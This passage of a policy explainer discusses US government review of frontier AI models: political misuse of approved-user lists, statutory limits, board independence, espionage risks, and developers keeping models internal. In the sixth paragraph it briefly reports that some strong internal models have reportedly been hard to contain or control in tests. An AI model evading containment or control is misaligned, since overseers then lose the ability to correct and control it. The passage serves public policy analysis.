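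The most serious objection concerns the power of whoever controls the list of approved users. In an article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president who gives the newest models to one party's campaign organisation but not the other's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but if the list were secret, the excluded party might never find out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that later administrations will use a regulatory choke point as a political tool, however good the original intentions. It prefers voluntary testing before release, which the Commerce Department already carries out.

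Voluntary testing gives the government no formal power to block a model, but that may do little to limit the government. In June, it nominally had a voluntary programme but used an old export law instead. Defining this power in a statute could limit it more effectively than leaving it undefined. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

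An independent board would concentrate power too. Its members would know which laboratories hold the most dangerous data, and a president who could dismiss them at will could influence their decisions. Since 2020, the US Supreme Court has widened presidents' power to remove agency heads, so a board might be less independent in practice than in law. Fixed, published rules would limit the damage, because an unfair decision is easier to prove when everyone can read the rule it broke.

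A central reviewer is also an attractive target for spies. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems would collect sensitive details of the best models in one place, and that reviewers may ask developers about their training data. If a model has learned a drug company's secrets, the company should find out before the review what the government will see and who else may see it.

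### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can avoid most of these decisions by never releasing the model. The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

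Anthropic is right about this. An internal model keeps all its abilities, and a thief can still copy its weights. Employees can misuse it, and some of the strongest internal models have reportedly been hard to contain or control in tests. A company that uses the model to write software or train its successor may spread its mistakes without ever releasing it. Internal use does keep the model away from people outside the company who would misuse it, which matters a great deal if its safeguards are weak.

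It also leaves the developer as the only judge. The 30-day review in Trump's order comes before a release to trusted partners, so a company that doesn't plan to release a model has no date to count from. In August, officials encouraged developers to submit models that were as close as possible to public release, according to Axios. A model that never gets that close could go unreviewed, however capable it is.

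The America First Policy Institute proposes to close this gap by requiring developers to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or exceeds their best existing one on the government's secret tests. The government would then learn of a dangerous model before anyone outside the company could use it. The NSA would also get much of the access it wants, including to unfinished models that developers may never sell. A separate testing body that has no use of its own for the models could receive the disclosures and tell the NSA only about abilities that threaten security.
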